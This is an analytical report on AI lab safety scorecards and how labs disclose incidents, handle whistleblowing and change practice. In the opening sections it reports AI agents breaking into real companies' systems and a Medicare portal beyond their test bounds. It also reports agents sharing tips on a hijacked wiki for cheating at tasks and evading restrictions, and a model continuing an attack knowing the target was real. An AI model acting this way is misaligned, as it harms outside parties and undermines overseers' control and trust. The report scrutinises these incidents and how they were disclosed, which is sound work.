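The incidents are a better test of how a lab handles bad news. Anthropic, graded B+, published seven days after it started its review. Google, graded B-, said nothing for about seven weeks, until journalists asked, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms Gemini AI breached three real companies*. OpenAI, also graded B-, had known about the wiki for weeks when Reuters reported it.

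The lab with the best grade was the quickest, which is mild support for the Index. But Meta does not fit the pattern. It had a D+ in Information Sharing, yet it had reported a similar incident by the time Google confirmed its own. Anthropic also published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, when other labs could expect questions about their own tests. Without that pressure, it might have taken longer or never have looked.

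Google made sure that the three companies knew about the intrusions, but it felt that the events did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It argued that the intrusions had caused no damage and compared them to a bug bounty, in which friendly hackers find weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. Google also said that its safety measures had worked because the model stopped by itself, Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reported.

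OpenAI reasoned similarly about the wiki, where its agents had left each other messages, including tips on cheating at tasks and getting around restrictions. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported.

These arguments have some force if all that matters is whether anyone got hurt, but they are much weaker if the public is supposed to learn what advanced models will do when a barrier fails. A bug bounty also follows rules the owner has agreed to, and nobody at the three companies had agreed to anything. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that models were going outside the bounds set for them and carrying out actual cyberattacks. The institute's indicator on serious incidents explicitly includes near misses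 and scheming by a model, so both cases arguably belong under it even if they did no damage. But each lab applied its own narrower test, and no outsider could question the result until the story became public.

OpenAI has since changed its position somewhat. The day after the Reuters report, it said its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

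### OpenAI's notice to the Australian government

In the Australian case, an agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved files that weren't public. The case can be used to judge how OpenAI notifies the people affected, but not whether the June evidence was complete, because it happened sixteen days after the cut-off. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

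The breach took place early on June 19, Australian time. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, speaking in New York, gave the American date, June 18.) OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for security tips from the public. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information, and it offered a briefing.

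The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, but it knew for at least the last 29 without telling the agency. Anthropic, by comparison, contacted the three organizations in its own case three days after it had identified all the incidents. Some of the later delay was on the Australian side. The agency's staff didn't see the email until the afternoon after it was sent, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way.

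A reader of the July report could have anticipated this from the institute's notes on the labs, but not from its letter grades. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both had a B-, but the evidence behind OpenAI's grade included the company's own statement that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Anthropic had published a procedure with steps and deadlines.

### Reports of research that labs held back

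When a model enters a system that someone else owns, the incident leaves traces outside the lab. A research paper that a lab decides not to publish leaves no such traces, so the public usually hears about it only if staff talk.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that the company considered strategic. According to one employee, the lab had also stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. Google DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish.

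Most of that account concerns commercial secrets, and Stein-Perlman would not object to all of it, since he wants labs to withhold some research that makes models more capable. The claim about the Gemini paper is much more serious for a scorecard on openness, but it comes from one unnamed person.

Google DeepMind's publication record can't settle the matter. The institute's yearly count of the company's safety papers was falling before the report appeared and rose in 2026, but a single suppressed paper would not noticeably change the count.

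Wired reported something similar about OpenAI in December 2025. According to its sources, the company had become reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do, and one departing economist had complained that his team was turning into an advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work and that the company had broadened the team's research. Even if the sources were right, this would not affect the Index's research indicator, because its definition of safety research does not cover studies of jobs and wages.

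In the most recent allegation, four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at what its agents had been doing but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers, according to NDTV's version of the story, *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation. If the four people were right, this would be worse than withholding a paper, because the lab would never have produced the finding.

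The scorecards have no good way to account for reports like these. The Index's research indicator uses a list of published work, so an unpublished paper can't lower the count. SaferAI reviews only safety frameworks. Three months after the Financial Times story, Google DeepMind had the second-highest score for boosting safety research on AI Lab Watch. A reviewer for the Index could consider press reports when choosing a grade, but individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer did.

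Missing documents are easier to catch because outsiders know to expect them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, and Fortune (2025) reported within weeks that critics saw this as a breach of the company's commitments, which included a 2023 pledge to publish reports on major new models.

### Why disclosure can cost a lab

Labs sometimes volunteer findings that make them look bad. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in its July report that Opus 4.7 had continued an attack after recognizing that the target was real. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what graders like to read, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching bad behavior. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a process for publishing more such findings,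 and the company intends to report some problems before it has fully fixed them.

The institute has credited this kind of candor in the Index at least once, when it praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency toward misaligned behavior. The company still got only a D in Information Sharing. For OpenAI, the institute highlighted its outside testing, its call for global governance institutions and its reports on people who misuse its products, none of which is an admission about OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's July report and OpenAI's September reports came too late for the summer edition, so the next one will show how reviewers treat them.

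Reviewers could easily count these findings against the labs that publish them. One of the new indicators in Current Harms covers major safety incidents and how labs respond to them. A lab that searches 141,006 test runs and publishes what it finds gives reviewers an incident to judge, which they would not have if the lab had never searched.

Disclosing an incident could slightly lower a lab's overall score. Suppose that reviewers weigh all the indicators in a domain equally. If disclosure took a lab from an A to an F on major incidents, one of nine indicators in its domain, the overall score would fall by 0.074. If the same disclosure took it from an F to an A on incident reporting, one of ten, the score would rise by 0.067, leaving a net loss of 0.007. This is an extreme case, because the major incidents indicator also covers the lab's response, and a reviewer might well reward a good one.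 Still, a lab's managers could reasonably doubt that disclosure would help their score.

Press coverage has a similar effect. Fortune (2026) introduced Anthropic's voluntary report by calling Anthropic the second major lab that month, after OpenAI, to reveal real-world hacks by its technology. Google had also learned of its own incidents by about then but escaped that week's coverage. Silence leads to bad press only if the incident comes out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, made OpenAI's weeks of silence about the wiki part of the headline. A lab therefore has good reason to disclose first if it expects to be found out, but much less reason otherwise.

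Several indicators in the Index work against this problem:

- Incident reporting gives credit for publishing reports on recent incidents.
- Publication freedom for outside testers would take the decision away from the lab, but no lab offers it before release.
- Independent review of a lab's own tests would make it harder to leave out a bad result, but no lab has it.
- Three of the four indicators in Governance & Accountability concern whistleblowing, which protects staff who report what their employer won't.

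The whistleblowing indicators are probably the strongest of these. With equal weights, they make up an eighth of the overall score, about seven times as much as incident reporting. They also match how some of this information came out, since people familiar with the matter revealed that OpenAI officials had already known about the wiki.

The Index also gives low grades to labs that publish almost nothing. DeepSeek and Mistral, for example, both have an F in Risk Assessment. Reviewers can mark a lab down for omitting tests they expect to see in a system card, but not for withholding a finding that nobody outside the lab has any reason to ask about.

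A high Information Sharing grade is good evidence that a lab publishes the documents reviewers know to look for and has made some written commitments. It is weaker evidence that the lab will disclose a problem quickly, because the support for that comes from a handful of cases in one unusual summer. It is hardly any evidence that the lab has no problems to report. When reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade in the domain, nobody at Anthropic knew that one of its models had already broken into a real organization's systems.

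## How labs, journalists and critics received the grades

Labs have said little in public about their grades. No lab pointed to a specific error in the evidence or cited a good grade in its own favor in the replies that TIME, Reuters, Euronews, The Independent and Axios printed.

### What the rated labs said

TIME covered the first edition of the AI Safety Index in December 2024 and the second, together with SaferAI's new ratings, in July 2025. Reuters covered the third edition in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025), and Axios covered the fourth. The table shows which labs replied to these outlets.

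| Grades | Article | Replied | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, December 2024 | TIME | None | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (TIME could not reach Zhipu AI, now Z.ai) |
| Index and SaferAI, July 2025 | TIME | Google DeepMind | Anthropic (not immediately) |
| Index, December 2025 | Kachwala | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |
| Index, July 2026 | Axios | Mistral | None named |

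Google DeepMind came closest to contesting the evidence. In July 2025 a spokesperson told TIME that the two reports left out some of the company's safety work and some industry benchmarks, without naming any. SaferAI's report does leave these out, because it assesses only safety frameworks. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, agreed that Google did some good safety research but said the company scored low because it made few solid commitments. The complaint applies less to the Index, which credits published research, uses several benchmarks and lets labs describe unpublished work in its survey.

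By December 2025, Google DeepMind had stopped publicly disputing the coverage. It told Reuters that it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced.

OpenAI defended its openness, saying that it shared its safety frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards. Davies (2025) reported in the Euronews article *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches' and no tech firm has AI superintelligence* that the institute's reviewers had criticized OpenAI for ambiguous safety thresholds, too little independent oversight and lobbying against state safety laws. In its statement to Euronews, OpenAI mentioned testing by independent experts but not the thresholds or the lobbying.

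xAI sent Reuters the words "Legacy media lies", apparently as an automatic response. It had been more cooperative with the institute, whose survey it answered for that edition. It did not answer the next one.

Anthropic has ranked first in all four editions and could most easily have used its grade as publicity, but it gave no comment to TIME, Reuters or Euronews. Its C+ may have been hard to promote, even though it was the highest grade.

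Chow's report for TIME on SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024 included no replies from the labs. In it, Campos explained that xAI got zero out of five because it had published almost nothing about risk management. He hoped xAI would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could raise the grade.

### Stein-Perlman and his readers

Most comments on AI Lab Watch came from people who already followed AI safety. Stein-Perlman wrote in his newsletter that xAI had not replied to his post calling its new safety framework "dreadful", and that no one else had told him they disagreed.

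In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Someone then asked why the site displayed so many numbers. The questioner was probably an Anthropic employee, since another reader said he had always thought the questioner and Stein-Perlman were the same person and now knew that Stein-Perlman did not work at Anthropic. The question was about the site's design and did not dispute Anthropic's score.

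Stein-Perlman replied that he knew of no better design and no good way to make the numbers less prominent while keeping their value. One of the site's designers also argued that without numbers readers would face a huge amount of prose, whereas a table shows them where labs differ most and which entries to open. That is a good reason to have numbers, but it applies almost as well to rough ones, so it does not show that a lab scoring 32% is more open than one scoring 28%.

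When Stein-Perlman launched the original site in April 2024, one reader objected that it gave Google little credit for protecting its models from theft, which the reader thought Google did better than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it. Google DeepMind made a similar complaint to TIME a year later.

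Stein-Perlman announced in September 2025 that he had stopped maintaining the site, but gave no reason. At the launch, he had said that feedback would help him decide whether to keep spending most of his time on it, and that he was looking for an institution to house it. By then he had also realized that the project was not on track to get much attention. Any of this may have contributed to his decision, but he rebuilt the whole site a year after the launch, so his early doubts cannot fully explain it.

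### What the press reported

Most readers know the grades only from news reports. The sample below adds three articles to those already mentioned: The Independent's *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study*; Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), which Fortune republished from Tech Brew; and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Article | Date | Main subject | What it reported about openness |
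|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | December 2024 | Overall grades, weak safeguards | Only the name of the transparency domain |
| TIME | July 2025 | SaferAI's percentages, overall grades | Google's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information |
| Kachwala | December 2025 | No strategy for controlling superintelligence | OpenAI's claim that it shares its work |
| Davies | December 2025 | The same, with comments on each lab | Who pays outside evaluators and whether they can publish |
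| The Independent | December 2025 | Existential safety grades | One sentence urging labs to be more open about their own assessments |
| Kulp | December 2025 | Existential safety grades | California's disclosure law, Google's whistleblowing policy |
| Axios | July 2026 | Weakened promises to pause development | Which labs answered the survey |
| eWEEK | August 2026 | What the grades mean for companies buying AI | Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing |

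All eight articles covered the labs' poor results on existential safety. Only eWEEK's text gave a grade for Information Sharing, and none reported how many safety papers a lab had published. A lab that published more research or fuller test results would therefore get little press coverage for it unless its overall grade changed. That weakens the reputational pressure the institute hopes to create.

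Davies gave the most detail on disclosure. She reported that Google DeepMind paid its outside evaluators, which reviewers thought undermined their independence, and that Z.ai was the only lab to allow uncensored publication of outside evaluations. (Z.ai reported no outside testing for the next edition.)

Some other coverage also mentioned disclosure. Tech.co's *Top AI Companies Are Falling Short on Safety* listed limited disclosure among the main differences between the best and worst labs, and The American Bazaar repeated the recommendation that labs share more about their internal assessments. Fortune (2025) cited the Index's general criticism in a story about xAI's missing safety report for Grok 4.

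Headlines usually concerned the worst grade or the ranking, as in Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The Future of Life Institute lists ten English, Chinese and Korean articles about the first edition, and none of their titles mentions disclosure or published research. The institute also encouraged this focus by announcing the second edition under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, although Cumming's announcement of the third edition called the labs' survey answers a "win for transparency".

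Some reports misdescribed the scorecards. The Independent promised in a headline to reveal the "most harmful" AI, which the Index is not meant to identify. Chow originally wrote that SaferAI had tested the models for flaws itself, and TIME corrected the article the same day. In July 2025 Semafor wrote that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" the previous October and that Meta had since overtaken Google DeepMind. SaferAI had changed both its scale and its evidence in between, so part of Meta's apparent rise could have come from the new method. TIME also compared the two sets of scores but noted that the method had changed.

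### The institute as campaigner and grader

The Future of Life Institute wants stricter regulation of the companies it grades. Axios pointed out that the institute had long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of the grading panel shared its concerns. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, often uses interviews about the grades to argue for new laws. In December 2025 he told Kulp that AI companies should have to convince experts that their models were safe before selling them, as drug companies do.

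The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) explains that Tegmark invited the panel and that the selection favored academics and nonprofit leaders to minimize conflicts of interest. This is a good answer to the worry that reviewers have financial ties to the labs, but it does not help much with the worry that they agree with the institute. Four of the seven reviewers on the first panel were still grading in 2026, including David Krueger, who had said in 2024 that it was "horrifying" that labs had no strategy to prevent human extinction. A reviewer with that opinion will probably give low grades for existential safety.

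Reviewers' views about AI risk should matter less for grades on openness, because whether a lab has published its system prompts or a safety framework is a question of fact. Those views could still affect how harshly a reviewer judges a gap. AI Lab Watch's grades can't show whether a less worried panel would have graded differently, because Stein-Perlman started the site out of fear that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

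xAI does not seem to have benefited from Elon Musk's support in the institute's early years, which Kachwala reported. The lab, which Musk founded, got a D- in the first edition and an F in the latest.

One indicator in the Index raises a more direct conflict, because the Future of Life Institute grades labs on whether they have endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. According to Davies, the institute organized that statement itself. The institute groups the statement with other forms of voluntary cooperation, such as reporting to the G7. But endorsing a ban gives the public no information about a lab's models, and a lab could publish every test result while opposing one.

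With equal weights, moving from an F to an A on this one indicator would have raised OpenAI's score only slightly, from 2.28 to about 2.35, but that would have changed its grade from a C to a C+.

The same arithmetic applies to the indicator for answering the institute's survey. Under equal weights, answering it might have raised xAI's grade from an F to a D-. The institute's defense is stronger here, because the survey is meant to fill gaps in what labs disclose and the answers become public. OpenAI, for example, admitted in its answers that it had no written duty to report incidents. Without some credit for answering, labs would have less reason to volunteer facts that could hurt them.

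Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside labs, and that participation by more than half the companies showed they cared. But the number of companies responding has not risen lately. Five of eight answered in the winter of 2025 and five of nine in the summer of 2026.

### Confidential grades and personal weights

A lab can't easily challenge its result because the grades are confidential and reviewers choose their own weights. The Future of Life Institute says that choosing weights lets experts emphasize what they consider most critical, but admits that it conflicts with full consistency between reviewers and domains.

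Confidentiality may help, since an academic who hopes to work with a lab could hesitate to give it an F publicly. But the institute could still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone. Readers would then know whether a C meant that everyone found the lab mediocre or that the panel was split.

### Chinese labs and open models

Much of the evidence in the Index consists of documents that American and European labs publish voluntarily or under new laws. Chinese law has different requirements, so a Chinese lab could comply fully and still have no safety framework to show reviewers.

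The Future of Life Institute includes background on Chinese rules in its grading sheets to reduce this bias, and reviewers seem to have used it. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, which suggests the labs got some credit for what the law requires. The reviewers still wanted more from the companies, and called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

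The results give only limited support to the charge of national bias. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished ahead of xAI, and Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which the institute considers a leader in AI safety regulation. Z.ai has a weaker excuse than the other Chinese labs for not publishing a framework because, as Zhipu AI, it signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, which include developing one.

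Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalized open-source work, because businesses that download its models can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself risky, and that openly available models allow independent scrutiny.

Mistral has a point about at least one indicator, which measures whether labs stop users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A lab can hardly prevent that once anyone can download the weights. But the institute's main advice to Mistral was to publish a safety framework and an account of its governance, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its results on safety benchmarks. Mistral could do all of that and keep its models open. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release model weights, and all three scored higher.

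Public weights let outsiders run their own tests, a valuable form of openness that the Information Sharing domain does not measure. The weights do not show whether Mistral ran its own tests or what it found.

### Who uses the grades

The clearest users of the grades are people who study or write about AI safety, including the institute, which borrows from the other two scorecards. In a blog post, United Nations University repeated the first edition's grades and asked whether people could trust AI if even the leading developers couldn't guarantee its safety. John McDermid directs CfAA, a University of York research center on the safety of autonomous systems. In the center's response, he explained why the low scores were unsurprising (CfAA, 2024).

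There is less evidence that businesses use the grades. eWEEK suggested that companies could use the Index to compare how AI vendors are run, but warned that the grades did not certify any model as safe. It advised buyers to ask vendors for current test results, any independent testing and their procedures for handling incidents. A large customer could learn more this way than the institute can from public documents, but the article named no company that had tried it.

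None of these articles describes a legislator or investor using the grades. The institute compares its criteria with existing laws to help reviewers interpret the evidence, but this comparison does not show that lawmakers consulted the Index.

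## Whether labs changed their practice

Since 2024, labs have published some information that they used to keep private. For example, Anthropic has made its whistleblowing policy public, and Meta has a fuller safety framework. But new laws, press investigations and campaigns also pressured labs during this period, so an improvement that follows a poor grade may have had another cause.

A convincing case that a scorecard caused a change would have four parts:

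- The scorecard asked for something specific.
- The lab did it afterwards.
- The lab gave the scorecard as a reason.
- No law, scandal or earlier promise explains the change equally well.

The table applies this test to the most promising cases.

| Change | Date | Likeliest cause | Effect of a scorecard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy | October 2024 | Scandal over its contracts with staff | Not of the AI Safety Index |
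| xAI published a safety framework | February 2025 | Its pledge at the Seoul summit | Unlikely |
| OpenAI started a blog on alignment research | December 2025 | Unclear | No evidence |
| Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy | Between late 2025 and June 2026 | Several pressures at once | Plausible, in part |
| Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Index | July 2026 | Other labs' scores fell | No |
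| Labs answered the institute's survey | Every edition | The survey | Yes |

### Whistleblowing policies

The Future of Life Institute has pressed labs harder on whistleblowing than on most subjects, devoting 15 of the 33 survey questions for its Summer 2025 AI Safety Index to it. Whistleblowing policies are therefore a good place to look for evidence that the Index changes what labs publish.

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy came too early to be an example of a lab changing its practice in response to the Index. The public copy that OpenAI cited in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) dates from October 2024. Hardin (2024) announced the first edition of the Index about two months later, on December 11, in *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures*.

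Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German group that supports whistleblowers, attributes the publication to revelations about OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses, which restricted what people could say about the company. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same explanation. This is a better explanation than the influence of AI Lab Watch, though AI Lab Watch already existed by then.

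OpenAI later revised the policy, and the Index may have had some indirect influence on the revision. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reviewed the new policy and found that it partly addressed one of the group's concerns. The policy now treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as violations of OpenAI's safety framework and gaps in its testing. OpenAI also promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI supports the institute's analysis of whistleblowing policies, so the group's pressure on OpenAI is hard to separate from the Index's.

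The evidence of change is stronger for Anthropic. In July 2025, Whistleblower-Netzwerk named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as labs that had not published their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's Index had called for publication that summer. In the institute's November 2025 document, one lab wrote that it had a non-public policy and added, "We expect to share more publicly in the near future." The lab was presumably Anthropic, because the answer links to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. By the Index's Summer 2026 edition, the institute counted only two of nine labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, as having a published policy.

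Anthropic therefore made the change after the institute had called for it in the Index. But its survey answer didn't give the Index as a reason, and the whistleblowers' campaign was asking for the same thing. The campaign cited the Index as support, so the institute could have influenced Anthropic both directly and through the campaign. California's SB 53, which came into force in the same period, requires large developers to give staff a way to report dangers anonymously, though it doesn't require them to publish their reporting policies. The Index probably contributed to the change, but it's impossible to say how much.

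The campaign's pressure had little effect on the other four labs on its list. A year later, none had published a full policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had taken partial steps, by giving the institute details in the survey or publishing related documents such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

### Frameworks, a research blog and Meta's rank

xAI's safety framework seems at first to be a success for SaferAI. xAI published it in February 2025, four months after SaferAI had given the lab a zero for publishing almost nothing about risk management.

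However, xAI had already signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which included a promise to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That promise explains why xAI published a framework that month, though the zero may still have made it more anxious to meet the deadline. In August 2025, a month after SaferAI rated that framework, xAI replaced it with one with weaker promises about disclosure.

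Little besides the timing suggests that the Index led OpenAI to start its blog on alignment research, which studies how to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. The blog began in December 2025, the same month the institute released the third edition of the Index. A lab could also start such a blog to recruit researchers or to share ideas with colleagues faster than a journal would. The institute's July 2026 review of OpenAI's progress mentions the company's outside testing, its call for global governance and its reports on misuse, but not the blog. The review would have been an obvious place to mention the blog if the institute thought the Index had inspired it.

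Meta rose from sixth place to fourth because xAI, previously fourth, fell to 0.65 and Z.ai, previously fifth, fell to 0.88. Meta's own score went up from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even at 1.10.

Meta improved its disclosure. The institute credits it with a framework that gives more detail on how it identifies risks and how its models could cause harm, and with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. But reviewers noticed the change in Meta's attitude after a leadership reshuffle, and SB 53 had come into force five months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The reshuffle and the law are each at least as good an explanation for the improvement as the D grade that Meta received in the winter.

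Some changes in the summer of 2026 also resembled what the institute wanted. In July, it advised OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. In September, after Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, the company set out a related but different process, for reporting misaligned behavior by its models. The institute had already used independent review of a lab's safety tests as an indicator, and had found that almost no lab had it. Anthropic began talks with METR about an outside review after finding that its models had broken into real organizations. In both cases, an embarrassing incident is the more obvious cause.

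### Answers to the survey

The clearest effect of any of the three scorecards is that labs answered the institute's survey, which no law requires them to do.

| Edition | Labs graded | Labs that answered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | At least one (xAI) |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | At least one (xAI) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | Five, including xAI |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | Five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai |

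Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that there was little or no interest in the survey at first. Participation has grown since then, but not after the winter of 2025. Five labs replied that winter, and five replied in the summer of 2026. The share of labs replying fell from 63% to 56% because the institute added Mistral, which didn't reply. xAI, which had replied in the past, didn't reply in the summer, so at least one of that summer's five labs had not replied in the winter.

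In their answers, labs disclosed facts they had not otherwise made public, some of them unflattering. OpenAI, for example, admitted that it had no written duty to report incidents.

But labs get credit in the Index for answering the survey, so their participation partly shows that they will do something easy to earn points. Tegmark gave Axios no example of a lab changing a decision because of the survey.

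### Weaker pledges to pause

Although some labs were publishing more, the Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 four leading labs had weakened or dropped a promise its reviewers considered especially important. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged, in some form, to stop development or hold back a model if it became too dangerous and they lacked adequate safeguards.

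The changes differ from lab to lab:

- Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary. In the version of its framework that took effect in February 2026, it promised only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing.
- OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behavior.
- Google DeepMind, in the institute's view, effectively voided the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its framework.
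- Meta also went back on its commitments to pause.

One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers worried most that each lab could now excuse itself by pointing to another. One lab's decision to relax its safeguards could then lower the standard for all of them.

The same companies had become more willing to talk publicly about slowing down. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development. The head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute points out that these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

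The labs' grades hardly reflected the retreat. Between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, Anthropic kept its C+ and Google DeepMind its C, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, and Meta's score rose. Anthropic had the best safety framework grade of all nine labs, a B-, even after making the change that reviewers criticized most. Reviewers gave it credit for still having the most detailed framework. But a lab that worries about its grade would learn from this that dropping a major promise has little effect on it.

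Publication didn't decline along with the pledges. In Existential Safety, the domain that includes published research, Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades rose slightly, while Google DeepMind's and Meta's stayed the same. Yearly counts of safety papers show no general decline in 2026 either. The institute still describes Anthropic's transparency as the best in the industry and says OpenAI now leads in Risk Assessment. The labs continued to tell people about risks, but they seem to have treated this as separate from promising to stop because of them.

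This difference makes sense if labs consider how much money each request would cost them. Publishing a paper or an existing policy costs little, but stopping work on a model while competitors continue could cost a lab billions of dollars, which is a lot to give up for a better letter grade.

### New legal duties

Laws are the main alternative explanation for labs' recent improvements because they require much of what the scorecards reward. The table covers the four legal instruments the institute compares with its indicators.

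| Instrument | What labs must disclose | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Safety framework, reports on each model and serious incidents, all to the EU's AI Office; public summaries in some cases | Duties under the AI Act began August 2, 2025; enforcement began August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report with each new model, both public; critical incidents, to the state | January 1, 2026 |
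| New York's RAISE Act | Information about safety protocols, to the public; safety incidents, to the state | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Labs must undergo independent audits | In force or due to take effect as of July 2026 |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. SB 53's strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their reports on new models must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act's normal deadline is 72 hours.

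None of these duties applied when OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 or when xAI published its framework in February 2025. The later changes are harder to separate from the law's effects. xAI revised its framework in August 2025, the month the European duties began. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy and Meta's fuller framework became public around or after the time SB 53 took effect. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

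Three of the four labs in the Index without a framework are Chinese, which is consistent with American law having made a difference. The fourth, Mistral, fits this explanation less well, because it is based in the EU and has committed to less than the leading American labs have published. But the EU code lets a lab send its framework to the AI Office without publishing all of it.

Competition explains the weaker pledges better and more simply than laws do. The threat of fines under SB 53 gives labs a reason to promise less, but OpenAI introduced its clause about competitors in April 2025, several months before California passed the law. The wording of the clause also suggests that competition was the reason.

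Scorecards are still useful under the new laws. Under SB 53, labs send incident reports to California's emergency services office, not to the public, so a lab could comply fully without its customers learning what happened. The law does make other documents public, but someone able to judge their quality still has to read them. *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) describes disclosure rules as a market-based form of regulation, in which the government makes companies publish information and much of the pressure to improve comes from the people who read it.

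A scorecard can also influence a law. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that policymakers drew on the index's first edition for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements. If so, any improvement the law causes may be partly due to the index. There is no comparable evidence for the AI Safety Index, AI Lab Watch or SaferAI's ratings.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

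Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured their own influence on companies more carefully than the three watchdogs have measured theirs. The researchers' index scores each company out of 100, with one point for each fact the company discloses adequately, from the sources of a model's training data to the company's policy on whistleblowers. In 2025, two researchers separately scored every company on all 100 facts, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion.

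| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that submitted reports | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | None; researchers gathered the evidence | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 of 19 contacted | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 of 23 contacted | 40.69 |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that an index can get companies to disclose more. The 100 indicators were the same as in 2023, but the researchers now asked companies to submit a report covering all of them. Companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company scored in both years published something new. For three companies (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer), the new information accounted for about half their points. The companies first published this information in documents they wrote for the index, so it is hard to think of another cause.

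Contact with the companies continued to affect scores in 2025. The researchers sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week for a first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose 9.71 points from about 31. Some of the gain came from correcting the researchers' mistakes, so the public got less new information than the increase suggests.

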